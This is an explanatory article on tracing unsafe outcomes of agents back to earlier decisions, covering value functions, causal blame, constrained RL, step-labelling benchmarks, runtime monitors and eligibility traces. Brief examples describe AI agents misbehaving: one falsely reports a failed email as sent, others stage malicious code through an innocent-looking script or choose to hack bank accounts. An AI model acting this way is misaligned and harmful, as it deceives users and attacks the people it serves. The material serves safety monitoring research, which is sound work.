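# Tracing unsafe outcomes back to the decisions that led to them

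## What it means to blame an earlier decision

Blame assignment is the problem of tracing an unsafe outcome back to the states and actions that led to it. It arises for any system that acts in sequence, such as a robot that ends up against a wall, a program that corrupts its own database, or a language model that handles someone's email and sends a file to the wrong person. Harm often appears some steps after the one that made it likely, when the system may no longer be able to avoid it. Most of the tools for assigning blame come from control engineering and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards and costs. "Blame" here means the share of an outcome that a method assigns to an earlier state or action, not a moral judgment.

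### A leak in four steps

Suppose an employee asks an office agent, a language model with access to a company's files and email, to share some customer feedback. (The example and its probabilities are invented.) The agent starts in state s0, where it opens either the raw customer records, with probability 0.5, or a file of aggregate data. Opening the raw records takes it to s1, where it either copies the raw data into a message, with probability 0.6, or redacts the data first. Copying the raw data takes it to s2, where it chooses to send the message either to an external address, with probability 0.5, or to an internal list. If it chooses the external address, the message enters the outgoing queue, which is state s3. Nothing stops a message in the queue, so the leak F always follows. Every other branch ends safely.

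In one run, the agent opened the raw records, copied them and chose an external address, and the data left the company. Which of these decisions is to blame?

A *state* is everything about the situation that affects what can happen next, and an *action* is what the agent does there. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, possibly at random; the office agent's policy is the probabilities above. A *run*, or trajectory, is the whole recorded sequence of states and actions. States and actions, together with the rules by which actions lead to new states and a reward or cost for each step, make up a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. So s2 has to include that the draft holds raw data. If it included only that a draft exists, a redacted draft and a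 raw one would look alike, and no single estimate of the risk could be right for both.

This assumption is harder to apply to real agents. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) includes in an agent's state the conversation so far, any retrieved text, and an environment that the agent sees only in part, and treats each complete response from the model as one action.

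The *value* of a state summarises what to expect from there on, given the policy. Charge a cost of 1 when the leak happens and nothing otherwise, and a state's value is simply the probability of a leak from that state. It is easiest to compute backward. From s3 the leak is certain, so the value is 1. From s2 the agent goes on to s3 half the time, which gives 0.5. In s1 it copies the data with probability 0.6 and then faces the risk of s2, so 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. In s0 it opens the raw records half the time, and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. (Only one run ends in a leak, so multiplying its three probabilities forward gives 0.15 as well.)

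| State | Situation | Choice in the failed run | Alternative | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | Request received | Open raw records (0.5) | Open aggregate data (0.5) | 0.15 |
| s1 | Raw records open | Copy the raw data (0.6) | Redact it (0.4) | 0.3 |
| s2 | Raw data in a draft | External address (0.5) | Internal list (0.5) | 0.5 |
| s3 | Message in the queue | None | None | 1 |

The rule behind this calculation is the *Bellman equation*, which gives a state's value in terms of the values of its successors:

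V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) · [c(s, a) + γ · V(s′)]

π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, c(s, a) is the immediate cost, and s′ is the next state. If an action can lead to several states, V(s′) is averaged over them. The cost of 1 occurs on the step from s3 into F. After F or a safe ending, nothing more can happen, so the value is 0.

The remaining symbol, γ, is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks costs and rewards the further off they are. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), discounting keeps the total finite when a run might go on forever, and it puts more weight on what comes soon. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it is fifteen steps away and 0.84 if it is seventeen steps away. Runs of known, finite length don't need discounting, so γ can be set to 1.

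The choice of γ affects how blame is assigned. With γ = 0.9, the value of s0 drops from 0.15 to about 0.11, even though a delay of a few steps before the leak doesn't make the customers any less exposed. With γ = 0, every state before s3 has a value of zero, so all the blame falls on the step where the harm appears. The example therefore uses γ = 1, which makes its values probabilities.

### The credit assignment problem

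This was easy to work out because the example came with its probabilities. Usually people have only a record of some runs and how each one ended, and they have to work out which actions the endings depended on. This is the credit assignment problem. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces it to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who asked in 1961 how to distribute the credit for a success among the many decisions behind it. Distributing blame for a failure is the same problem, with negative credit instead of positive.

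Minsky's main example was a game such as chess, where the player learns only whether the game ended in a win, a loss or a draw. He asked whether, if a game involves a million decisions, each one could take a millionth of the credit. He thought this works in special cases where the decisions are independent enough of one another, but that machines of that kind are correspondingly weak at solving problems. The office agent's choices depend heavily on one another. The agent could copy the data only because it had opened the raw records, and the external address does harm only because the draft contains that data.

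The problem has grown as runs have become longer. Zhang puts a typical run of a language-model agent at ten to more than a hundred turns, and cites one setup on software-repair tasks that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). If the only feedback is that the task failed, and the training method spreads the blame evenly across the run, one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it.

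### Risk, cause and answerability

People who ask which decision was to blame may mean different things. They may want to know how risky the situation was at each point, which is a question of prediction. They may want to know whether changing a particular action would have changed the outcome, which is a question of cause. Or they may want to know who should answer for the harm, which is a moral and legal question.

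The values in the table are predictions, and the highest belongs to s3, where the agent had nothing left to decide. A state can be dangerous purely because of what came before it, even if the actions taken there make no difference. Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate this with a small maze in which the first move alone determines the result. Every later move on the winning side leads to a win, so each has an excellent expected outcome, but a different move would also have won. They conclude that credit must reflect how necessary an action was as well as its expected outcome.

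Changing any one of the three choices in the failed run makes the run end safely, so all three were equally necessary causes of this leak. The rising values 0.15, 0.3 and 0.5 don't affect this result. Lawyers use the same test. Carro and Lagnado (2026) note in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* that liability requires the defendant to be the factual or "but-for" cause of the injury.

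Averaged over many runs, the three choices again differ in their effects. If we return the agent to s0, make it open the raw records and then let it follow its usual policy, 30 percent of runs leak, compared with none when it opens the aggregate data. Copying rather than redacting raises the chance of a leak by 50 percentage points, and picking the external address rather than the internal list raises it by 100. So opening the raw records was strictly necessary for the leak that happened, but it raises the chance of a leak by only 30 percentage points. Both are correct causal claims. Zhang therefore treats a causal claim about a step as incomplete until it specifies the alternative action, the policy followed afterwards and the way of scoring the result, because changing any of these changes the quantity being estimated.

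These average effects equal differences between values because the example has no hidden variables. When there are some, prediction and cause can differ, as Zhang shows in a short proof. Suppose an agent always does A when a hidden coin shows heads and B when it shows tails, and every run succeeds. In one possible world, A would also have succeeded on tails, while B would have failed on heads. In another, B would also have succeeded on heads, while A would have failed on tails. Choosing A rather than B raises the average success rate by a half in the first world and lowers it by a half in the second. The agent never goes against the coin, so the two worlds produce identical logs, and no amount of such data can show whether choosing A raises or lowers the success rate.

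This matters for safety critics, which are learned functions that predict a future violation from a state and an action. A critic can predict well on runs like those it learned from and still be wrong about what would follow from a different action. Zhang classes critics and language-model judges as predictive proxies until someone calibrates them against real continuations or interventions. One such intervention is a counterfactual rerun, which restores an earlier state and changes the action there. Pignatelli and colleagues describe a trade-off between action values and causal influence. Action values capture statistical correlation, which is easier to learn and enough for choosing good actions, but less reliable when the environment changes. Causal influence is more reliable then, but much harder to learn.

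Neither kind of number is enough to determine who is answerable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most accounts of moral responsibility share: a causal connection to the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to act otherwise. A counterfactual test gives evidence about the causal connection, and a prediction gives evidence about knowledge if somebody could have seen it at the time. Neither shows whether people were free to act otherwise or how to divide responsibility among them. The encyclopedia's standard case is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and weak follow-up of accident reports all contributed, and the investigators found it hard to blame any single person.

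People's judgments of blame can also differ from their judgments of cause. Carro and Lagnado gave participants a story in which a user tells an AI system to make money by hacking bank accounts, and the system does it. Participants' estimates of how likely the loss would have been without the user did not differ significantly from their estimates of how likely it would have been without the AI. But they rated the user's blame at 86.7 out of 100 and the AI's at 47.4. When the user in the story asked only for money and the AI chose hacking by itself, they rated the AI's blame at 73.7 and the user's at 49.7. These ratings are evidence of how people assign blame in short fictional stories, but they don't establish how people should assign it.

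The office agent cannot be held legally liable for the leak. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* (2025) likens AI systems to dogs, which the law treats as objects that can injure people but cannot be liable for it. A lawsuit would have to target people or companies, such as whoever gave the agent access to raw records and permission to write to outsiders. According to CalMatters' *AB 316* (2025), a California law enacted in October 2025 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI acted on its own, though evidence about cause and foreseeability remains admissible. An estimate that raw records lead to a leak three times in ten might well serve as evidence of foreseeability, but it would not decide the case.

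### What the answer is for

Which kind of blame is worth computing depends on what someone means to do with it.

Stopping a run in time requires a prediction, because the outcome does not exist yet and the reason for the risk makes no difference to the decision to halt. Suppose a monitor halts the office agent whenever the chance of a leak reaches 0.5. It halts the agent at s2, before the agent has picked an address, and half of the runs it interrupts would have been harmless. At a threshold of 0.3, it halts the agent earlier, at s1, but seven in ten interruptions are unnecessary. At a threshold of 0.9, only s3 is risky enough to trigger a halt, so the monitor never raises a false alarm but also never prevents a leak.

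To train a policy, the developer needs to know which actions to make rarer, and by how much. This requires a comparison between actions, averaged over many runs, that takes little enough compute to repeat. Opening the raw records is harmless 70 percent of the time, and some tasks presumably require it, so a penalty at full strength could teach the agent to avoid the records altogether. The right penalty also changes as the agent learns. Once the agent picks the internal list every time, opening the raw records carries no risk in this model, and the earlier estimate is out of date. Correlation is often good enough for training, but if training suppresses an action that merely tended to accompany the harm, the harm will continue.

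An investigator looking at a single failed run mostly wants to know what would have changed it, but the answer still depends on the purpose of the inquiry. Air accident investigators work under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation. Their sole objective is to help prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability, according to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*. An inquiry into the leak with the same objective would look beyond the agent's three choices to the queue. The leak always follows from s3 only because nobody built in a delay. If the queue held outgoing messages for ten minutes so that a person could cancel them, the risk at s3 would fall below 1, as would the risk at every state before it. An investigator could not have found this change through the backward calculation, which includes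 only the agent's alternatives.

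## Recording the violation and labelling the steps before it

Tracing a leak back to a decision starts from a record that the leak occurred, and the form of that record limits which methods will work. Often people have only a one-word verdict on the whole run, which isn't enough to directly apply a method that needs a number for every step.

### Five ways to write down a violation

| Form | The office agent's leak | What someone must supply | What it permits |
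|---|---|---|---|
| Failure state | The run reaches F | A test that recognises F | Computing the chance of a violation from each state |
| Cost per step, with a budget | Cost of 1 per leak, at most 0.1 per run on average | A price for every harmful step | Weighing severity, and training within a limit |
| Safety margin | No natural measure | A measurable quantity and a limit | Seeing how close a safe run came |
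| Temporal-logic property | Never send outside while the draft holds raw data | Definitions a program can check | Checking every step, and blocking actions that break the rule |
| Verdict on the whole run | "Unsafe" | One judgment per run | Comparing many runs to find the steps that accompany violations |

A natural safety requirement is a limit on the probability that a run ever enters a failure state. The office agent leaks in 15 percent of runs, so it would meet a limit of 20 percent but not one of 10 percent. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) calls this a joint chance constraint and notes that it is hard to optimise directly. Most researchers replace it with a limit on costs.

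The standard model for costs is the *constrained Markov decision process*. It adds a cost C(s, a) and a budget b to the ordinary decision process, and asks for the policy that solves

maximise E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ b

where R is the reward and E is the average over runs. Costs can express severity, which a failure state cannot: a leak of a thousand records can cost more than a leak of one. But the budget applies only to the average. A policy that costs nothing in nine runs and 10 in the tenth meets a budget of 1. A stricter version limits the cost at every single step, and *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes this as significantly harder, because the policy has to stay safe at each step whatever chance does.

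A budget can still guarantee a limit on the probability of a violation, as *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows for a run of T + 1 states and a tolerated probability δ. Each unsafe state adds 1 − δ/(T + 1) to the total, and each safe state subtracts δ/(T + 1), so a run with N unsafe states totals N − δ. Keeping the average total at or below zero therefore keeps the average of N at or below δ. The probability of at least one unsafe state can't exceed the average number of them, so it is also at most δ. This holds exactly when there is no discounting. However, a policy can meet the probability limit and still fail the budget. If one run in a hundred goes wrong and then stays unsafe for 50 steps, the probability of a violation is only 0.01, but the average number of unsafe states is 0.5, so the policy would fail a budget set for δ = 0.05. The office example avoids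 this problem by counting the leak only once, on entry to F.

Deciding how much to penalise each step is often the most laborious part. According to *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024), writing a cost function that penalises all unsafe behaviour can be infeasible, so its method learns one from evaluators, whose task is easier if they only have to label each step safe or unsafe. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) gives the example of a car that leaves its lane. Time spent outside the lane is easy to measure, but the same few seconds may be fine at low speed to avoid an obstacle and unacceptable at high speed on a clear road. A person can judge the whole drive without being able to write a rule that separates the two cases.

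For physical systems, a safety margin is more useful than a yes-or-no label. If a robot must stay half a metre from people, its margin is its distance from the nearest person minus half a metre. The lowest margin in a run distinguishes a comfortable pass from a near miss, which a yes-or-no label would treat alike. Leaks have no obvious equivalent. The unredacted names in a draft can be counted, but the count doesn't measure how close the draft is to causing a leak, because a draft full of names may have no recipient.

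Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, is well suited to describing the leak. The rule in the table would be written G ¬(external ∧ raw), where G means "at every step". Temporal logic can also express order, such as "no external message before a manager approves it", as long as the state includes whether the manager has approved.

### Once violated, always violated

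A verdict on a whole run doesn't show at which step the first violation occurred. Verdicts on parts of the run can narrow this down if violations are irreversible. Low and colleagues assume they are, meaning that once a run has violated the constraint, every longer version of it also counts as violating. If the run is acceptable up to step 20 and unacceptable up to step 40, the first violation lies somewhere in steps 21 to 40. An annotator can keep halving the interval, so finding the step in a 64-step run known to be unsafe takes six more verdicts.

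The assumption of irreversibility always holds when the violation is a total of non-negative costs passing a limit, because the total never falls. It fails for quantities that can recover. For example, a trading agent may exceed its permitted net loss at noon and be back within it by evening. The assumption also fails when the label describes the present, such as "is off its lane", because the car can return. Rewording the label as "has left the lane" restores irreversibility, but the label then doesn't distinguish an agent that repairs its mistake from one that carries on. An agent trained only on this kind of label gains nothing by restoring a file it has deleted.

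An irreversible label is also different from an irreversible change in the world. Reinforcement learning algorithms conventionally assume that an agent can eventually get from any state to any other. Wachi and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when an agent cannot recover from a catastrophic action, and cite a 2012 algorithm by Moldovan and Abbeel that requires the agent to remain able to return to its initial safe state. The office agent's label changes at F, but the agent cannot get back from s3, so intervening in time requires labels on earlier steps.

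### Three landmarks before the harm

*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) marks three steps in each unsafe run of a language-model agent. The *signal* is the first step at which the risk is visible from what has happened so far. The *boundary* is the step whose execution violates the policy (the rules the agent is supposed to follow). The *last preventable step* is the latest one at which an intervention still prevents the harm. They come in that order but can coincide. These steps also define what a monitor should do when it checks each proposed action. It should let the agent continue before the signal, ask for clarification from the signal until the boundary, and stop the agent from the boundary through the last preventable step.

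The office agent made three choices: it opened the raw records, copied them into a message, and picked an external address. Which steps count as landmarks depends on the rule the annotator has in mind.

| Rule | Signal | Boundary | Last preventable step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data must not leave the company | Copying | External address | External address |
| Raw data must not go into messages | Opening | Copying | External address |
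| Feedback requests call for aggregate data only | Opening | Opening | External address |

All three rows are reasonable, and a company may well have written none of these rules down. Even once the rule is settled, an annotator might think that opening the raw records already reveals the risk, and move the signal in the top row one step earlier.

A monitor that halts the agent at any one of the three choices prevents every leak, so the labels mostly determine how much harmless work it interrupts. Halting the agent when it tries to open the raw records stops half of all runs, and halting it at the copying step stops 30 percent. Waiting until the agent chooses the external address stops only the 15 percent that would have leaked.

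The annotators agree on the last preventable step because nothing stops a message in the queue. With the ten-minute delay suggested earlier, they might disagree, because a person could cancel the message after the agent had sent it, and the last chance to prevent the leak would come later. But Gu and colleagues tell their labeller to find the earliest agent action that realises the harm, and to count an attempt even if it fails. Under these instructions, the landmark stays at the external address even with the delay. The two definitions give the same step only when the harmful action is also the last chance to intervene.

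### Whether preparation counts as harm

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler scheme that labels only the *first hazard step*, the first action in a run that, if carried out, would do a specific harm or cause a dangerous change in the situation. The action must cross the safety boundary on its own, given the evidence in the run, so actions that merely look sensitive or unsafe don't count. If the record doesn't settle where the boundary was crossed, the run keeps its overall label but is left out of timing measurements. In one example, an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and then creates a public link to it. Creating the link is the first hazard step because only the link exposes the file. For the office agent, the same reasoning points to the external address, though an annotator could argue that putting raw data into a message is already a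 dangerous change.

However the violation is recorded, the steps before it are hard to label. In *Agent MechSuits*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that run commands on a computer, some with malicious tasks. Every step of such a task may contribute to the attack, but labelling them all harmful would confuse the intent of the task with what each step does. It would also make a detector less useful for deciding when to intervene. Labelling the preparatory steps harmless, however, would understate their risk, because an agent may create an innocent-looking empty script and later fill it with malicious code.

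They solve this by labelling a step harmful only if its output directly performs, writes or triggers an unsafe operation. They state that the other steps may still carry risk. A refusal counts as harmless even within a malicious task. When they examined the errors of AGrail, an existing monitor, they found three cases in which it had flagged a step where the agent refused or did nothing harmful, apparently because the task was malicious.

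Luo and colleagues add a separate label to the step just before each harmful one to capture some of the missing risk. They had only 13 examples from one model and 31 from another to test this on, because the small models they used tended to attempt the whole attack in one command instead of preparing for it.

Lin and colleagues use a graded label instead. A step that comes d steps before the hazard gets the value exp(−(d − 1)/1.5), for d up to 3, and steps in safe runs get 0. If the external address is the hazard, copying the data gets 1 and opening the records gets 0.51. A model trained on many runs of the office agent would average these values with the zeros from safe runs. Its prediction for copying would settle near 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which happens to be the true chance of a leak after that action. Its prediction for opening the records would settle near 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.15, half of the true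 0.3. The graded label depends on how many steps away the harm was, so it shouldn't be read as a probability.

### How well models find the risky step

*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can locate risky steps when nobody is attacking the agent and the failure is its own. The benchmark has 596 runs, averaging 24 steps, with 978 risky steps in total. Sixty of the runs are reconstructions based on safety audits of office agents, and the rest are synthetic. The researchers make a risky synthetic run by inserting one to three failures into a safe one, so they know where each failure is meant to be.

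Each risky step gets one of five labels, according to what went wrong there:

- *Goal*: the user did not authorise the action.
- *Capability*: the available tools or permissions do not support it.
- *Factual*: the agent asserts something without evidence.
- *Procedural*: the agent skips a required check or confirmation.
- *State*: the agent is wrong about what has already happened.

The labels describe the failure itself, regardless of its consequences. Sending an email without authorisation is a goal failure, even if it causes a privacy leak. In one run, the mail server times out, but the agent tells the user that the email has been sent. That report is the risky step, because the user now has no reason to try again.

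Models did much better at judging whole runs than at finding the risky steps in them. The scores below are F1 scores, which are high only when a model finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best at finding risky steps in the main comparison.

| Task | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trained people |
|---|---|---|
| Is the run safe or unsafe? | 80 | 91 |
| Which steps are risky? | 59 | 90 |
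| Which steps, with the right one of five labels? | 46 | 82 |
| Which steps, with the right one of twelve subtypes? | 36 | 73 |

The test scores location leniently, accepting any answer within three steps either side of the correct step. Its scoring of labels is less fair, because the annotators used a fixed order of priority when several labels fitted and the models' instructions did not include the full order. Larger reasoning budgets did not consistently improve the scores. The tested models, the newest of which came out in spring 2026, are behind today's best, so the scores may understate what current models can do.

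Seeing what happened after the failure also seems to help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 82 at telling safe runs from unsafe ones when it saw full runs, with equal numbers of each. When it saw unsafe runs only through the first risky action, it scored 64 and missed about 60 percent of them. The later steps may contain the consequences of the failure, or further failures that are easier to see.

### Agreement between annotators

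Evidence on whether people agree about the exact step is limited. Wang and colleagues had three annotators review 1,147 candidate runs. The annotators agreed on 81 percent of pairwise judgments, a kappa of 0.54 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). But they were deciding whether to accept or reject a whole run, so these figures don't measure agreement on the exact step. The benchmark includes only runs that all three accepted, which makes its labels more reliable but probably also removes many of the ambiguous cases an investigator would meet.

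Lin and colleagues did measure agreement on location. On three benchmarks that lacked step labels, two reviewers chose the same first hazard step in 80 to 88 percent of cases and came within one step of each other in 90 to 95 percent. This agreement is fairly high for such a judgment, but both reviewers started from labels proposed by GPT-5.1, which may have brought their answers closer together. A difference of one step can also matter a great deal, as in the office agent's run, where it separates copying the data from sending it out.

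Gu and colleagues rely on models throughout. A version of GPT-5.6 reads the complete run and proposes the landmarks. A second model is given only the proposed label and what was visible at that step, and it accepts, revises or rejects the label. This should catch some labels that depend on hindsight. To check the result, the researchers scored 14 monitors both by how many unsafe runs each flagged at all and by how many it flagged no later than the labelled harm step. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.99.

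That is good evidence that the harm labels don't come much too early, since early labels would have made many correct warnings count as late. It is weak evidence that the labels are in the right place, because the two scores would have matched perfectly even if the labeller had marked the last step of every unsafe run. The check also doesn't test the signal or the boundary, the landmarks on which the three annotators of the office agent's run disagreed.

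## Spreading the cost of a failure over the steps of a recorded run

When annotators disagree about where a run went wrong, or were never asked, the record of a failure contains only the steps and a cost at the end. *Eligibility traces*, which date from the 1980s, spread that cost over the earlier steps according to how recently the agent visited each state. Newer decomposition methods compare many runs that ended well or badly and learn which steps distinguish the bad ones.

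### Learning from changes in a prediction

Traces come from a method for learning to make predictions. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) describes a forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. If the forecast is 50 percent on Monday and 75 percent on Tuesday, a temporal-difference method raises Monday's figure on Tuesday, because Tuesday's forecast rests on more evidence. It doesn't wait until Saturday to find out whether Monday's figure was too low.

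The *temporal-difference error* (TD error) measures the surprise in a single step:

δ = c + γ · V(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the current estimate for the state the agent is leaving, c is the cost of the step, and V(s′) is the estimate for the state it reaches. Suppose the office agent's estimates are already correct. Opening the raw records raises the chance of a leak from 0.15 to 0.3, an error of +0.15. Opening the aggregate data lowers it from 0.15 to 0, an error of −0.15. The agent makes each choice half the time, so the errors cancel out on average and the estimate for s0 stays the same.

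The simplest method, TD(0), multiplies the error by a small step size α, adds the result to V(s), and leaves all other states alone. TD(λ) changes earlier states as well. It keeps a number e(s) for each state, the state's eligibility trace, and does three things after every step:

1. Multiply every trace by γλ, where λ is a number between 0 and 1.
2. Add 1 to the trace of the state the agent has just left.
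3. Add α · δ · e(s) to the value of every state.

This example applies the method to the failed run, with all values starting at zero, a step size of 0.1, no discounting and λ = 0.9. The first three steps have zero cost and lead from one zero estimate to another, so their errors are zero. The step from s3 into F has an error of 1. By then the trace of s3 is 1, and the traces of s2, s1 and s0 have decayed to 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. The table shows how much each value rises, with two other settings of λ for comparison.

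| State | λ = 0 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | 0 | 0.0729 | 0.1 |
| s1 | 0 | 0.081 | 0.1 |
| s2 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| s3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With λ = 0, the effect of the leak moves back one state per run. If the same failure happens again straight away, the value of s2 rises to 0.01, because s2 leads to a state whose value is now 0.1. The value of s1 first changes on the third failed run in a row, and the value of s0 on the fourth, when it reaches 0.0001.

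Safe runs also change the estimates. If the agent opens the aggregate data in its next run, the estimate for s0 falls from 0.0729 to about 0.0656. Over many runs, with a step size that gradually shrinks, the estimates settle at the true values of 0.15, 0.3, 0.5 and 1 whatever λ is. So in a small example like this one, λ affects how blame is spread after a few runs and how fast the method learns, but not the final estimates.

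### Choosing λ

Raising λ makes the estimates depend more on what happened in each run and less on the current estimates for later states. With λ = 1, the estimate for s0 moves toward the outcome of each run, which is 1 in 15 percent of runs and 0 in the rest. These outcomes have the right average, but their standard deviation is 0.36. With λ = 0, the estimate for s0 moves toward the estimate for the next state. Once the later estimates are correct, that is either 0.3 or 0, with a standard deviation of only 0.15. Until then, the estimate for s0 moves toward wrong values. Intermediate values of λ are a compromise between the bias of a low λ and the variance of a high one.

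The bias can be permanent. Van Hasselt, Madjiheurem and colleagues (2020) point out in *Expected Eligibility Traces* that a learner may be unable to represent the true values if different states, such as a raw draft and a redacted one, look alike to it. Its estimate is then an average over those states. The lower λ is, the more the learner relies on this average when it updates the values of earlier states.

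The rule above adds 1 to a state's trace on every visit, which is called an *accumulating* trace. An alternative is a *replacing* trace, which resets to 1 on each visit. The two differ when the agent visits a state more than once. Suppose the agent copies the raw data, deletes the draft, copies the data again and then sends it, visiting s2 twice. When the leak occurs, the accumulating trace of s2 is 0.9 + 0.729 = 1.629, so s2 gets more blame than s3. With a replacing trace, s2 gets 0.9, as before.

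*Reinforcement Learning with Replacing Eligibility Traces* (Singh and Sutton, 1996) showed that the method corresponding to replacing traces is unbiased and, in the long run, has a lower mean squared error than the method corresponding to accumulating traces, which is biased. Replacing traces also did significantly better on Mountain-Car, a standard test problem, and depended less on the exact settings. *True Online Temporal-Difference Learning* (2015) presents a version of TD(λ) that removes the need to choose between the two kinds of trace. This version learned at least as fast as the regular methods in every domain tested, and often faster.

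### Recency in place of cause

The main weakness of traces is that they use recency as a stand-in for cause. After one failed run, TD(λ) ranks the four states purely by how late they came. The most blame goes to s3, where the agent had no choice, and the least to s0, where the agent opened the raw records. Any other failure that passed through four states would produce the same four numbers. Chelu, Borsa and colleagues (2022) write in *Selective Credit Assignment* that states closer in time to a prediction error "receive more blame for this error".

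In a long run, reducing blame by a factor of λ for each step back from the end can leave an early mistake with almost none. Suppose a run has 64 turns and the fatal error is at turn 3. With λ = 0.9, turn 3 gets 0.16 percent as much blame as the last turn. With λ = 0.99, it gets 54 percent as much, but the dozens of correct turns after it all get more than it does.

Sutton writes that an important advantage of exponential decay is that a computer can update it at each step from current information alone. He also writes that other weightings may suit particular applications, so the decay is not a theory of how causes work.

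More runs partly correct this weakness. Once the values are correct, the TD errors of a failed run are more informative than its traces. In the office agent's run, the errors are 0.15 for opening the raw records, 0.2 for copying them, 0.5 for picking the external address and 0 for the final step out of the queue. If the agent had also spent ten steps formatting the records before copying them, each of those steps would have an error of 0, since formatting leaves the chance of a leak at 0.3. But learning correct values takes many runs, including failed ones, and a developer may have seen only one or two leaks.

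### Blame for routes the agent did not take

If failures are rare, it helps to learn more from each one. Van Hasselt and colleagues give the example of an agent that picks up a key, opens a door and finds a reward. An ordinary trace credits picking up the key, but not picking up a spare key elsewhere or using another entrance, though either could have led to the same reward.

Their *expected trace* replaces the record of how the agent got to a state on this occasion with an average over all the ways it has got there:

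z(s) = E[e | the agent is now in s]

The method learns this average from earlier runs, whether or not they ended in a reward, and uses z in place of e in the TD(λ) update. This changes nothing in the original office example, because the only way to reach s3 is through s0, s1 and s2. But suppose the agent can also get raw data into a draft by forwarding an old attachment, and has reached s2 this way half the time. When data leaks after the agent opens the raw records, an ordinary trace raises the value of s1 by 0.081. An expected trace raises the values of s1 and the attachment state by about 0.04 each, so the agent learns that the attachment is dangerous before forwarding it has caused a leak.

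Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that expected traces produce the same update on average as ordinary ones, with equal or lower variance, as long as the state includes everything relevant to the future. In one experiment, an agent wandered at random across a grid and had a one-in-five chance of a reward at the end. When the first reward came, in the seventh run, TD(0) updated a single state, TD(λ) updated the states along that run's path, and expected traces also updated states along paths from earlier runs. In another experiment, up to 128 parallel chains of states led to the same final state. The error of TD(λ) grew quickly with the number of chains, while that of expected traces grew much less.

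In *Predecessor Features*, Bailey and Mattar (2022) learn the expected trace by temporal differences, so each state's estimate builds on the estimate for the state before it. They tested the method on a six-by-six board of the game Plinko, where a falling ball bounces left or right at random. The method learned the true values faster than TD(λ) at every setting they tried, except for a slow start when it learned the trace very slowly.

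These methods are better for training than for investigating a single failure. In the office example, they would attribute this leak partly to an attachment that the agent never opened. Van Hasselt and colleagues call this counterfactual credit assignment, but the method only updates the states that have often come before the current one, without changing an action to see what happens.

Another approach is to decide which states should be eligible for blame. Chelu and colleagues multiply what each state adds to the trace by a weight. They tested this on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, replacing about half of the agent's observations with random noise. With equal weights, the agent played far worse than usual. When they gave the noisy observations a weight of zero and adjusted λ to match, it recovered its normal performance. The test was favourable because the agent received a signal that marked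 the noisy observations.

The agent makes no choice at s3, but doing the same there would leave the estimate for s3 at 0, and the updates for the other states use that estimate. With λ = 0.9, the estimates for s0, s1 and s2 would settle at 0.135, 0.27 and 0.45, all 10% too low.

Poorly chosen weights can even make the value estimates grow without limit. Chelu and colleagues give an example with two states whose values depend on one shared parameter, w. The first state's value is w and the second's is 2w. There are no rewards, so both values should be zero. But if the method updates only on steps from the first state to the second, and the discount factor is above 0.5, each update raises w, which raises the target of the next update by even more.

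### Traces in language-model training

Methods that train language models on checkable answers, such as solutions to maths problems, have mostly not used traces. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used method, the model writes several answers to a question and the trainer scores each one relative to the group. Every token in an answer gets the same credit or blame. *Selective Successor Eligibility Traces for RLVR* (Mou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces S-trace, which adds a trace to GRPO. For each earlier token, the trace stores the parameter change that would make that token more likely, and this stored change decays by a factor of λ with each new token.

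Here a trace gives early steps more weight, the opposite of what TD(λ) does after a single failure. GRPO has no value estimates, so it applies the score of the whole answer at every token instead of one large error at the end. Each token's weight is its own share plus a decayed share from every later token. If the office agent's three choices were tokens and λ were 0.9, opening the records would have a weight of 2.71, copying the data 1.9 and picking the address 1. In an answer of several thousand tokens, all but the last few dozen would have a weight close to 10, so the trace alone would barely distinguish between most of the steps.

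S-trace also lets a token receive credit from later tokens when GRPO has stopped adjusting it, which happens in a given update once the token's probability has moved past a limit. With an ordinary trace, the token would lose that credit. S-trace also passes credit back only to the 20 percent of tokens where the model was most uncertain what to write next, since the reasoning could most easily have gone another way there. Every token still gets its own direct share of credit.

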